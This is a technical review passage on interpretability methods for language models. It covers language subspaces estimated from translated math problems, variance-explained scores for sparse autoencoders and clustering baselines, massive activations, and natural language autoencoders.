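The first estimator, MEAN-SVD, averages over all problems in each language. It then uses singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind PCA, to split the eleven means into a shared vector and the leading directions in which they differ. A second pass makes the shared vector perpendicular to those directions. Because there are eleven means, the rank (the number of directions kept) is at most ten. At rank ten, the subspace contains every difference between two language means.

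The second estimator, DIFFPCA, averages each problem's eleven activations and subtracts this average from each of them. It scales the resulting residuals to length 1, so that a few large ones cannot dominate, and runs PCA on the residuals from all problems together. The resulting subspace can have a rank far above ten.

One control subspace comes from running the same scaled PCA on the activations themselves, without using language labels or subtracting each problem's average. The other is a random subspace of the same rank.

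The mean of h(i, t) − h(i, s) over all problems equals the difference between the two language means, so pairing does not affect the estimate when the differences are averaged. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) defines its language vectors as means of paired differences, which makes them differences of class means as well.

Matching the texts across languages makes each language's mean more trustworthy. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the mean-based method for language models using unrelated web text in each language, and warned that such means can mix language with meaning. If the Thai pages are mostly about travel and the German pages about football, the means also differ by topic. Matched texts improve the means, but learning about individual cases requires keeping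 the differences between matched texts separate instead of averaging them.

### What matching removes

Suppose every problem appears in every language. Each activation is then the overall mean plus three parts: one that depends only on the problem, one that depends only on the language, and an interaction, which is whatever this problem does in this language beyond the first two. The variances of the three parts add up to the total. Call them C for content, G for language and Q for the interaction. With language as the class,

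b = G / (C + G + Q)

In a translation difference the content part cancels, and so does any offset shared by all activations. The share of the differences that the language means can predict is therefore

G / (G + Q)

Two networks with the same b can have very different values of this second share:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Content variance (C) | 80 | 10 |
| Language variance (G) | 10 | 10 |
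| Interaction variance (Q) | 10 | 80 |
| Share of single activations predicted by language (b) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of translation differences predicted by language | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In network A, translating a problem changes its activation in much the same way for every problem. In network B, the change depends mostly on the problem, so few individual changes resemble the difference between the language means. We can distinguish these networks using matched pairs, but not from class means and b alone.

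### How much of the individual differences the subspaces capture

Punglia and colleagues measured capture, the share of a translation difference's squared length that lies inside a subspace, and averaged it over problems and language pairs. They fitted the subspaces on half the MATH problems to test on the other half, and on all of MATH to test on MGSM. Capture fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The figures below are from each model's low point, so they are close to the worst case.

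| Model | MEAN-SVD, MATH | DIFFPCA, MATH | MEAN-SVD, MGSM | DIFFPCA, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 47.9% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9% | 49.4% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5% | 47.9% | 32.8% | 39.5% |

Ten directions that contain all the variation among the language means captured 42–59% of the individual differences on new problems from the same collection. The random subspace captured 0.28% in Qwen2.5, so the language means reflect a pattern that also occurs in single cases.

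DIFFPCA's small lead is largely due to how it chooses its directions. PCA on unscaled residuals would find the ten directions with the highest pooled capture on the fitted data, and DIFFPCA differs from that only in its scaling and centring. Its score is therefore best read as an estimate of the most that any ten directions could capture. The mean-based subspace does well by that standard, reaching 87–97% of the DIFFPCA score on MATH.

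Capture is a lenient test because it squares each movement, which removes the sign. Suppose translation moves half of the problems 3 units along some line and the other half 1 unit the opposite way. The two languages' means differ by 1 unit, and the line captures 100% of every problem's difference. But predicting the mean movement for each problem explains only 1/5 of the average squared movement and gives the wrong direction for half of the problems.

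The study does not report the stricter score, G/(G + Q), which is the share the mean differences predict. That share cannot exceed the share the MEAN-SVD subspace captures, because the mean differences lie entirely inside that subspace. For Qwen2.5 on MATH, the score is therefore at most about 0.43, so at that layer more than half of the change in activations when a problem changes language is specific to the problem.

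In the same layer, DIFFPCA's capture rose slowly with more directions, from 47.9% at rank 10 to 56.5% at rank 20 and 74.0% at rank 100. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that individual translation differences were even more spread out in small encoders trained from scratch on up to 100 languages. These differences took up as much as half of the available dimensions.

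### Do the two subspaces overlap?

Punglia and colleagues report that the capture curves for the two subspaces rise and fall together across layers, with correlations of 0.988 or higher. They note that this does not show that the directions are aligned, and they do not report angles between the subspaces.

In Qwen2.5, components 11 to 20 of DIFFPCA add 8.6 percentage points, so ten directions orthogonal to its first ten could capture at most about that much. The MEAN-SVD subspace captures 43.1%, so by this rough bound at least 34 of those points must come from directions it shares with DIFFPCA. A few strong directions could account for most of that shared variance, and the rest of the two subspaces might still differ.

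Both subspaces also overlap with the directions of ordinary PCA. On MGSM, the PCA control captured 26.5% of the translation differences in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, slightly more than MEAN-SVD did. DIFFPCA captured more than the control in all four models. The control might score high because language is such a large source of variance that PCA finds it without labels, or because translation moves activations along directions that vary a lot for many reasons.

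The result also depends on how one runs the PCA. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined layers of Qwen3 and other models where as few as two components hold 98% of the variance. A probe limited to the components holding that 98% identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was 96–99% accurate. They used activations from tokens throughout each sentence and did not rescale them. Punglia and colleagues scaled the activations and used a single token position, which probably kept extreme activations from dominating the top components in this way.

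### What changes along with the language

Punglia and colleagues note that translating a problem also changes its tokenization, wording and possibly the representation of the mathematics itself, so they call what they measure "language-associated variation". Matching problems across languages cannot separate these changes, because they occur together in every pair.

Filtering the pairs can reduce the problem. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which also pairs prompts by meaning, drops pairs with very different lengths, many untranslatable names or a lot of code. Comparing two wordings of a problem in one language would show how much movement comes from rephrasing alone.

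The language directions may also encode sentence meaning. Bafna and colleagues built a second subspace from pairs of different sentences in the same language, and its leading directions overlapped with those of the language subspace far more than expected by chance.

The drop in capture from MATH to MGSM is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because MGSM has easier problems and better translations, and the amount of fitting data changed.

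### Language remains readable after removal

Punglia and colleagues projected the subspaces out of the MGSM activations and tested whether linear probes could still identify the language. Removing ten MEAN-SVD directions lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on the original activations to 24–36% in three of the models, but the probe still reached 95% in R1-Distill. Guessing gives about 9%. Removing the ordinary PCA directions lowered accuracy about as much in the same three models, and removing random directions had no effect.

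Probes retrained on the edited activations were at least 99.7% accurate in every test. If all classes have the same mean, a logistic probe cannot lower its average loss by using the activations. Removing ten MEAN-SVD directions makes the language means of the MATH problems equal, but the probes were trained on MGSM activations. Their accuracy shows that the MGSM means also differ in directions outside those ten. These differences may be small, since a probe can cancel unrelated variance, as in the character-count example.

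### Effects on answers

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, proposed removing the mean-based subspace to improve reasoning. They weakened it in the middle layers, strengthened it near the output and tuned the amounts for each language. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MGSM rose from 69.8% to 70.8%, and the share of answers in the question's language rose from 79.8% to 84.4%.

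Punglia and colleagues tried 37 fixed versions of this edit on the same model, with both subspaces and several ranks and strengths. They also counted how often an answer was both correct and in the right language. The two best versions used the mean-based subspace:

| Edit to Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten MEAN-SVD directions (most correct answers) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
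| One MEAN-SVD direction (best on both together) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by three points, but nearly a fifth of the answers switched to another language or became unidentifiable. Only three of the 37 versions improved the joint score. The best gain, 1.6 points, is about 44 answers out of 2,750, and the researchers chose that version using the same problems they scored it on. DIFFPCA captured more of the translation differences but did not produce the best result on either measure.

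Putting the worked examples and answer cue in English, while keeping the problem in its own language, had a similar effect without any editing. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points. Part of the accuracy gain from the edits could come from shorter answers. In the unedited runs, 79% of Telugu answers hit the 512-token limit, and an answer that switches to a language that needs fewer tokens is more likely to finish.

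A single direction can control the output language, even though ten directions do not contain all the information about it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, searched the principal components of activations in two languages for the one that best separated the languages. Adding a multiple of that component at one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B changed the output from English to 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for a random vector of the same length.

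### Shuffling the pairs

In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether correct matching matters. They used LLaMA-2-7B to turn sentences into vectors for search and comparison, then removed from those vectors a language subspace estimated from 1,500 sentences in 15 languages. Their paired method resembles DIFFPCA without the scaling. The first column below is an average over English tasks, and the other three measure how well the vectors match sentences with their translations.

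| Subspace removed | English tasks | Tatoeba | FLORES | BUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 44.3 |
| Random | 46.8 | 12.2 | 24.9 | 43.1 |
| From language means | 50.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 90.9 |
| From shuffled groups | 52.3 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 95.7 |
| From matched groups | 54.6 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 97.1 |

Language means alone provide 65–88% of the improvement in matching translations and 41% of the improvement on English tasks. Shuffled groups do better than language means, which Lin and colleagues attribute to using residuals instead of averages.

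Another possible explanation is that removing dominant directions improves sentence vectors whatever those directions encode. If a shuffled group contains one unrelated sentence per language, its residuals keep all of the variance between languages and 14/15 of the variance within them, so the method finds nearly the same directions as PCA without labels. Holmström and colleagues cite earlier work in which spreading activations more evenly improved similarity scores across languages. Keeping content fixed adds 1.4 to 5.1 points, measured as the difference between shuffled and matched groups.

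## Sparse autoencoders and cluster centres

Researchers train and score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on single activations, so the results don't depend on extrapolating from class means. The standard score, FVE, can still mislead. The causes in the three cases below were, in order, the formula, the lack of a simple baseline, and a single direction that held most of the variance.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

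An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z₁ to z_m, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + offset

An SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has coordinates. Activations in Qwen-2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates, and Delisle and Tan used 14,336 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. PCA with 64 components uses the same 64 directions for every activation, while an SAE can use a different 64 each time.

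Training reduces the average squared error between x and x̂. Some designs also penalise large feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The TopK design keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope the resulting directions match concepts the model itself uses.

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so an error of 5 might be small in one layer and large in another. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as its reason for preferring FVE, which divides the error by the variance. Its SAE had an FVE of 0.9978 on image activations.

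An FVE also needs to be reported with the number of active features, because using more features almost always raises the FVE. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plotted FVE against the number of active features and found a smooth trade-off, with no bend to suggest a natural number of features.

Another common test puts the reconstructions back into the running model and measures how much worse its predictions become. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. On a scale from 0% (as much damage as setting the activations to zero) to 100% (no damage), the SAE scored 98.2%. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its training compute. The choice of reference matters here too, because zeroing the activations does so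 much damage that even poor reconstructions look good by comparison.

### High scores with the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types had an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

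They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The FVE fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. An SAE with 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions starts with many random directions to build on. However, the constraint still lets the directions change substantially, since up to 36% of each one's squared length can be perpendicular to its starting point.

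In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) varied the model instead of the SAE. In many settings, common measures of SAE quality did not distinguish trained transformers from randomly initialised ones.

### Two formulas for one score

Stefan Heimersheim, who posts on the forum LessWrong as stefanhex, in *stefanhex's shortform*, warned in 2025 that researchers were using different formulas under the same name. Some used the pooled formula, which divides the total error by the total variance. SAELens and SAEBench, two popular software packages for training and testing SAEs, instead computed a ratio for each activation and then averaged the ratios:

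FVU (per-sample) = (1/N) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² )

Both formulas average the same ratios. The per-sample formula weights all activations equally, and the pooled formula weights each one by its squared distance from the mean.

Suppose a layer produces 20 activations, of which 18 lie at distance 1 from the mean and two lie at distance 10, on opposite sides of it. One SAE is accurate on the far activations and the other on the near ones:

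| | Squared error, near activations | Squared error, far activations | Pooled FVE | Per-sample FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.5 each | 1 each | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Second SAE | 0.1 each | 50 each | 0.53 | 0.86 |

For the first SAE, the pooled FVU is (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/(18 + 200) = 0.05, and the per-sample FVU is (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.01)/20 = 0.45. Which SAE is better depends on which formula is used.

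The per-sample formula is also unreliable for activations near the mean. If a 21st activation lay 0.1 from the mean and had a squared error of 0.5, its ratio of squared error to squared distance would be 50. Including it would lower the first SAE's per-sample FVE from 0.55 to about −1.8 but barely change its pooled FVE.

Heimersheim found that the two versions were roughly proportional across SAEs trained on the same layer, but that the ratio between them varied by layer. Either version will usually rank SAEs correctly if everyone uses the same one.

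He had not done so himself. He had compared SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M with k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. He calculated the cluster scores with the pooled formula but took the SAE scores from a website that used the per-sample formula. The clusters appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched them.

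With the pooled formula used throughout, the clusters explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as the simplest SAEs and less than the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the variance, but that error had a much smaller effect.

### Cluster centres as a baseline

Heimersheim had at first taken the high FVEs of SAEs as fairly strong evidence that activations are sums of a few features. He worried that the SAEs might only be exploiting clusters in the activations. If so, an ordinary clustering method should do about as well.

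A cluster centre is the mean of a class that the clustering algorithm chose. Replacing each activation with its cluster's centre therefore predicts the activation from its class label, and the FVE of this prediction is the between-class share b for those clusters. An SAE would do the same if it could use only one feature at a time, always at the same strength.

Heimersheim gave k-means as many clusters as the SAEs had features, either 4,096 or 16,384, for activations with 512 coordinates. Applying PCA first raised the clustering score to roughly that of the simplest SAEs. Josh Engels tried to reproduce the work and got only 60% with clusters on Pythia. On GPT-2, Engels found that clusters did about as well as a TopK SAE with four active features.

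After the correction, Heimersheim considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. That seems right, because the better SAEs beat the clusters but use dozens of numbers to describe each activation, while k-means uses one.

### Why fitted clusters score above labelled classes

For next-token classes, b was only 0.09–0.21 in most of the language models in Abrahao's study. Those figures come from other models and another layer, but there are also general reasons to expect a much higher b for fitted clusters.

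K-means groups activations into classes that make b as large as possible. It assigns each activation to a cluster based on the activation itself, so topic, position and anything else that strongly affects the activation can influence the label. A next-token label, by contrast, depends only on the text.

Neither advantage requires the data to contain real clusters. For example, points that evenly fill a 14-dimensional cube have no gaps between clusters. Cutting every side of the cube in half produces 2¹⁴ = 16,384 smaller cubes. Because their sides are half as long, the variance within each small cube is a quarter of the original variance, so the centres of the small cubes explain the other 75%.

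For Gaussian data with equal variance in d dimensions, information theory limits the FVE of K centres on new data to

1 − K^(−2/d)

| Dimensions with equal variance | Highest FVE for 16,384 centres |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.04 |

A high score for clusters shows that a few directions or a few compact groups account for most of the variance, but not which of the two.

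Heimersheim tentatively reported 70–85% on random data, but said he had not checked the code and warned readers not to trust the number. By the limit above, Gaussian data spread evenly over 512 dimensions could not produce this result, but random data could if most of their variance lay in a few directions, as is often true of real activations. A useful baseline would be random points with the same covariance as the activations, as in Abrahao's test of token categories.

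Small samples raise the score further. In one run, Heimersheim fitted the centres on 100,000 activations, or about six per cluster when he used 16,384 clusters. Random labels would give an expected b of 0.16 on those activations, and 0.016 on the million activations he used in another run.

### Adding local directions to each centre

K-means ignores all differences within a cluster. A natural extension gives each cluster a few directions of its own. *SplInterp* (2025) compared both methods with a TopK SAE on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAE had a smaller error than k-means, but a larger error than k-means with one principal component added to each cluster.

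Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did something similar at scale with a Mixture of Factor Analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the region, W_k contains ten directions that belong to that region alone, and z says how far the activation lies along each. They trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations, starting from k-means centres.

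The table gives the mean squared error on new text. Errors can be compared only within a row, because the layers differ in scale.

| Layer | K-means, 32,000 centres | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
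| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

With equal numbers of centres, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA. The local directions thus removed roughly a quarter to a third of the variance that the centres left unexplained, although training also moved the centres a little. If k-means had an FVE of 0.80, a ratio of 1.4 would give the MFA an FVE of about 0.86. With ten local directions per region, the MFA with 1,000 regions matched or beat k-means with 32,000 centres.

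Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lowest error in every setting, but their results include four exceptions among twelve comparisons. Three are at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, where even k-means beat the SAE by a wide margin. The layer 8 results probably reflect a mismatch between this SAE and the test data more than any strength of clustering.

Intervention tests examined which part of the MFA carries information that the model uses. Each test replaces selected parts of an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes as intended. For facts about a place, such as its continent or language, using only the centres worked as well in Gemma-2-2B as using the whole MFA. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. In that case, the information the model used was in the within-class part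 of the activation, which a cluster average discards.

A single factor analyser with no clusters did equally well on places, so that result is weaker evidence for separate regions than it looks. The single analyser reached only 35% on the multiple-choice task, so separate regions did help there.

Shafran and colleagues report that, on average, 96% of an MFA reconstruction is interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs, when each part is weighted by its length. An MFA centre includes the offset that all activations share, so if the centre has a recognisable theme, the offset is counted as interpretable too. It would be useful to repeat the comparison after centring, which removes the offset.

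### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values that occur in a few coordinates for a few tokens. Early layers produce them, often at the first token of a text, and much of the attention in later layers goes to that token.

A few such tokens can account for most of the variance. Suppose one coordinate is 100 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If all the other coordinates together have a variance of 11, this one has 90% of the total, and two cluster centres are enough to explain that 90%.

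Delisle and Tan separate the two parts of the score by splitting each error e into a piece along the first principal component (PC1) and a piece at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up:

‖e‖² = ‖e along PC1‖² + ‖e outside PC1‖²

The variance splits in the same way. Let E₁ and E₂ be the total squared errors along and outside PC1, let V₁ and V₂ be the corresponding variances, summed over activations, and let V be V₁ + V₂. Then

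FVU = (E₁ + E₂)/V = (V₁/V)(E₁/V₁) + (V₂/V)(E₂/V₂)

This is the weighted average given earlier, with w = V₁/V. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total, so the first term is negligible and the FVU outside PC1 is close to the reported FVU divided by 1 − w. They call the variance outside PC1 "content variance".

| Model | Share of variance on PC1 | FVE, total | FVE outside PC1 |
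|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

Qwen has the best total score but the worst score outside PC1. Even there, the SAEs explained more variance than ordinary PCA. With 64 coefficients outside PC1, PCA left 59% of Qwen's content variance unexplained, while the SAEs left 32% on the same activations. For Pythia-70M, PCA left 34% and the SAEs left 12%.

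Heimersheim's clustering test used Pythia-70M, so PC1 probably explains much of the clusters' success. If the clusters captured PC1 almost perfectly, as the SAEs do, their total of 87% would mean they explained only about 28% of the variance outside PC1. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different texts and may have used different layers.

Massive activations also widen the gap between the pooled and per-sample formulas. In GPT-2, the pooled FVU was 0.004 over all tokens and 0.094 when Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with very long activations. These tokens are about 1% of the total, so a per-sample average over all tokens would be much closer to 0.094.

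The length of the test texts also affects FVE. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 and 2,049 tokens. Total FVE was 97.6% on the short passages and 88.1% on the long ones, where first tokens make up a smaller share of the tokens. Outside PC1, FVE was slightly higher on the long passages, at 82.2% compared with 80.6%.

The problem also occurs in the vision model DINOv2, where PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance and SAEs with a total FVE of 98.7% explained only 66% of the remaining variance. There might be a similar gap behind the 0.9978 for aircraft images.

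### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called PC1 bypass. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained content variance from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the reconstructions did 44% less damage to the model's predictions when put into the running model. In the other models, content error fell by only 1–5%.

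Qwen gains so much because its standard SAE wastes features. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for anything else. Bypass uses one extra coefficient per activation, but 99% of Qwen's improvement remained when Delisle and Tan removed one feature to compensate.

Only the FVE outside PC1 measures what a bypass SAE learned, because the method copies PC1 from the input. Total FVE includes the copied component, so it is not a fair score.

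Bypass also makes the most important features more reproducible. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from one feature that points along it, or from two that lean to opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. Infinitely many such pairs exist, and training runs with different random starts find different ones. Deleting one feature of a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the deleted feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important in one run had no match in another. With bypass, in every model that had shown the problem, at least 73% of the top 50 had a match.

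Simpler remedies work in some models. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. Training without the extreme tokens is riskier. A GPT-2 SAE trained this way matched the standard one on ordinary tokens, but its total FVE over all tokens was −2.5.

Whitening, which rescales the principal components to more equal variances before training, reduced Qwen's content error by 39% but made its total error 2.4 times as large, so it would have seemed harmful if judged by total FVE alone.

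A model's predictions can depend on PC1 even if an analysis sets it aside. When Delisle and Tan replaced every activation's PC1 component with the overall average, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen. Using the average for each token position instead brought Llama's loss back to 2.6, so its predictions depend on little in PC1 beyond token position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.4.

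## Text descriptions of single activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and trained NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. As with SAEs, FVE is computed on single activations, so averaging over a class cannot inflate it. But FVE alone does not show how specific a description is or whether it is true.

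For example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and not relying on single claims.

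### Training the two models

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads those paragraphs and outputs a vector. Training has four steps:

1. Run the original model on texts cut off at random points, and record the activation at the last token of each.
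2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read each text and list the features that a model would need to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This is the warm start.
4. Let the verbalizer write its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small squared error, while the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild the activations.

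A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as FVE increased.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and use the pooled, centred FVE. The scaling discards the activations' lengths, but it limits the influence of massive activations. A unit vector's squared distance from the mean is at most 4, so 1% of tokens can add no more than 0.04 to the variance.

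FVE is usually 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and then rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. On pages that accompany NLAs for open models, kitft reports a final FVE for Qwen2.5-7B (*nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*), and ceselder reports values from before and after reinforcement learning (*Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*).

| Model | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Source |
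|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | typically 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8, lowest for Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 0.75 | kitft |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 | ceselder |

Many SAEs have a higher total FVE, but they can describe an activation with dozens of exact numbers. The rows are also hard to compare because their layers, texts and training budgets differ.

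### How much a general description could score

A description that gave only an activation's class could score at most the between-class share b, which was 0.09–0.21 for next-token classes in most of Abrahao's models. NLAs score far higher, so their descriptions almost certainly contain more information than a guess at the next token.

An English description can define a much narrower class, though. If it quotes the last dozen words of a text, the class may have only one member. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well activations can be reconstructed from such a quotation alone. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text. Its FVE on new documents was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at the last 12 positions.

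The last 12 tokens alone were therefore enough to reach about 80% of that NLA's score. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA, so they might have conveyed much of the activation by copying. Copied text does contain individual content, but a reader who already has the text learns nothing from it about what the model is doing.

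In a series of robustness tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor trained on Claude's summaries had an FVE of 0.61 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised the NLA's score to 0.70. Claude had read the texts but never saw the activations, so summarising the text was enough to reach most of the final score.

The last paragraph of each summary, which covers the final token and what should follow it, contributed the most to the score. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached 0.67. These tests don't show how a purely thematic description, such as "a medical article", would score, because all of them kept details from the end of the text.

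### Random and shuffled descriptions

Someone who reproduced the method on Qwen2.5-7B compared the NLA's descriptions with two kinds that should give poor reconstructions. For the random baseline, the verbalizer describes a vector of random noise, and the reconstructor's output is compared with a real activation. For the shuffled baseline, the reconstructor gets a description of a real activation from a different text. An NLA can beat the random baseline just by learning roughly where a layer's activations lie, but it can beat the shuffled baseline only if its descriptions distinguish between texts.

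The shuffled baseline is easier to beat than the average activation, which has an FVE of 0. To see why, measure all vectors from the overall mean and set the total variance to 1. Let R be the average squared length of the reconstructions, and C their average dot product with the correct activations. Expanding the squared error gives

FVE = 2C − R

With shuffled descriptions the dot products average out to zero, so

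FVE (shuffled) = −R

Descriptions beat the shuffled baseline whenever C is above 0, but beat the average activation only if C is above R/2. Suppose a reconstructor has an FVE of 0.75 and its reconstructions have the best possible lengths. C and R are then both 0.75 and the shuffled score is −0.75, so the gap between the FVE and the shuffled score is 1.5, twice the FVE.

A stricter test would shuffle descriptions only within each class. Suppose 0.50 of the 0.75 comes from differences between classes and 0.25 from differences within them. Shuffling within classes then gives a C of 0.50 and leaves R at 0.75, so the FVE is 2 × 0.50 − 0.75 = 0.25. The average of the real and shuffled scores, (0.75 + 0.25)/2, equals the 0.50 that comes from differences between classes. This average would directly measure how much of an NLA's score class-level descriptions could account for.

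The reproduction shuffled descriptions across 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, computer code and Reddit. If the five sources were equally common, about four fifths of the texts were paired with a description of a text from a different source. A description that identified only the source would therefore have beaten the baseline.

### Four measures and the retrieval test

The same reproduction applied a verbalizer trained at layer 20 to activations from all 28 layers. All four measures it used were best at layer 20.

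| Measure | What it compares | Layers 10–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of the reconstruction and the original | above 0.50 |
| Normalized error | Distance between the two after scaling both to length 1 | well below both baselines |
| FVE | Squared error and the variance of the activations | above 0 |
| Recall | Whether the original ranks in the top 10 of 500 candidates from the same layer | above 0.40 |

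The first three are closely related. Since the squared error between unit vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), the normalized error contains the same information as the cosine. FVE also depends on how spread out the activations are. If c is the average cosine and m is the length of the mean of the unit-length activations, their variance is 1 − m², and

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c)/(1 − m²)

FVE is positive only when c exceeds (1 + m²)/2. An average cosine of 0.5 is therefore never enough, and if m² is 0.5, the cosine has to exceed 0.75.

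Away from layer 20, the results depended on the measure and baseline. The descriptions beat the random baseline at every layer and the shuffled baseline at every layer except 0, 1 and 27. But only layers 10 to 25 had a positive FVE, a cosine above 0.50 and recall above 0.40. A description from another layer can still help tell texts apart, even if its reconstruction is a worse guess than the average activation.

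Recall tests whether a reconstruction captures what is specific to an activation, which cosine can miss. If m² is 0.5, guessing the mean direction for every input gives an average cosine of 0.71, but recall is at chance (10/500, or 2%) because the guess is the same for every activation. Recall depends on which candidates are most similar to the reconstruction, and a shared offset makes all of them similar.

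A recall of 0.40 is 20 times chance, but class-level content could explain some of it. If 100 of the 500 candidates came from each source, a description that identified only the source would have a recall of 10/100, or 0.10. A description that narrowed the candidates to 25 equally likely ones would reach 0.40 without distinguishing among those 25. Taking all 500 candidates from one class would make the test much harder to pass with general descriptions.

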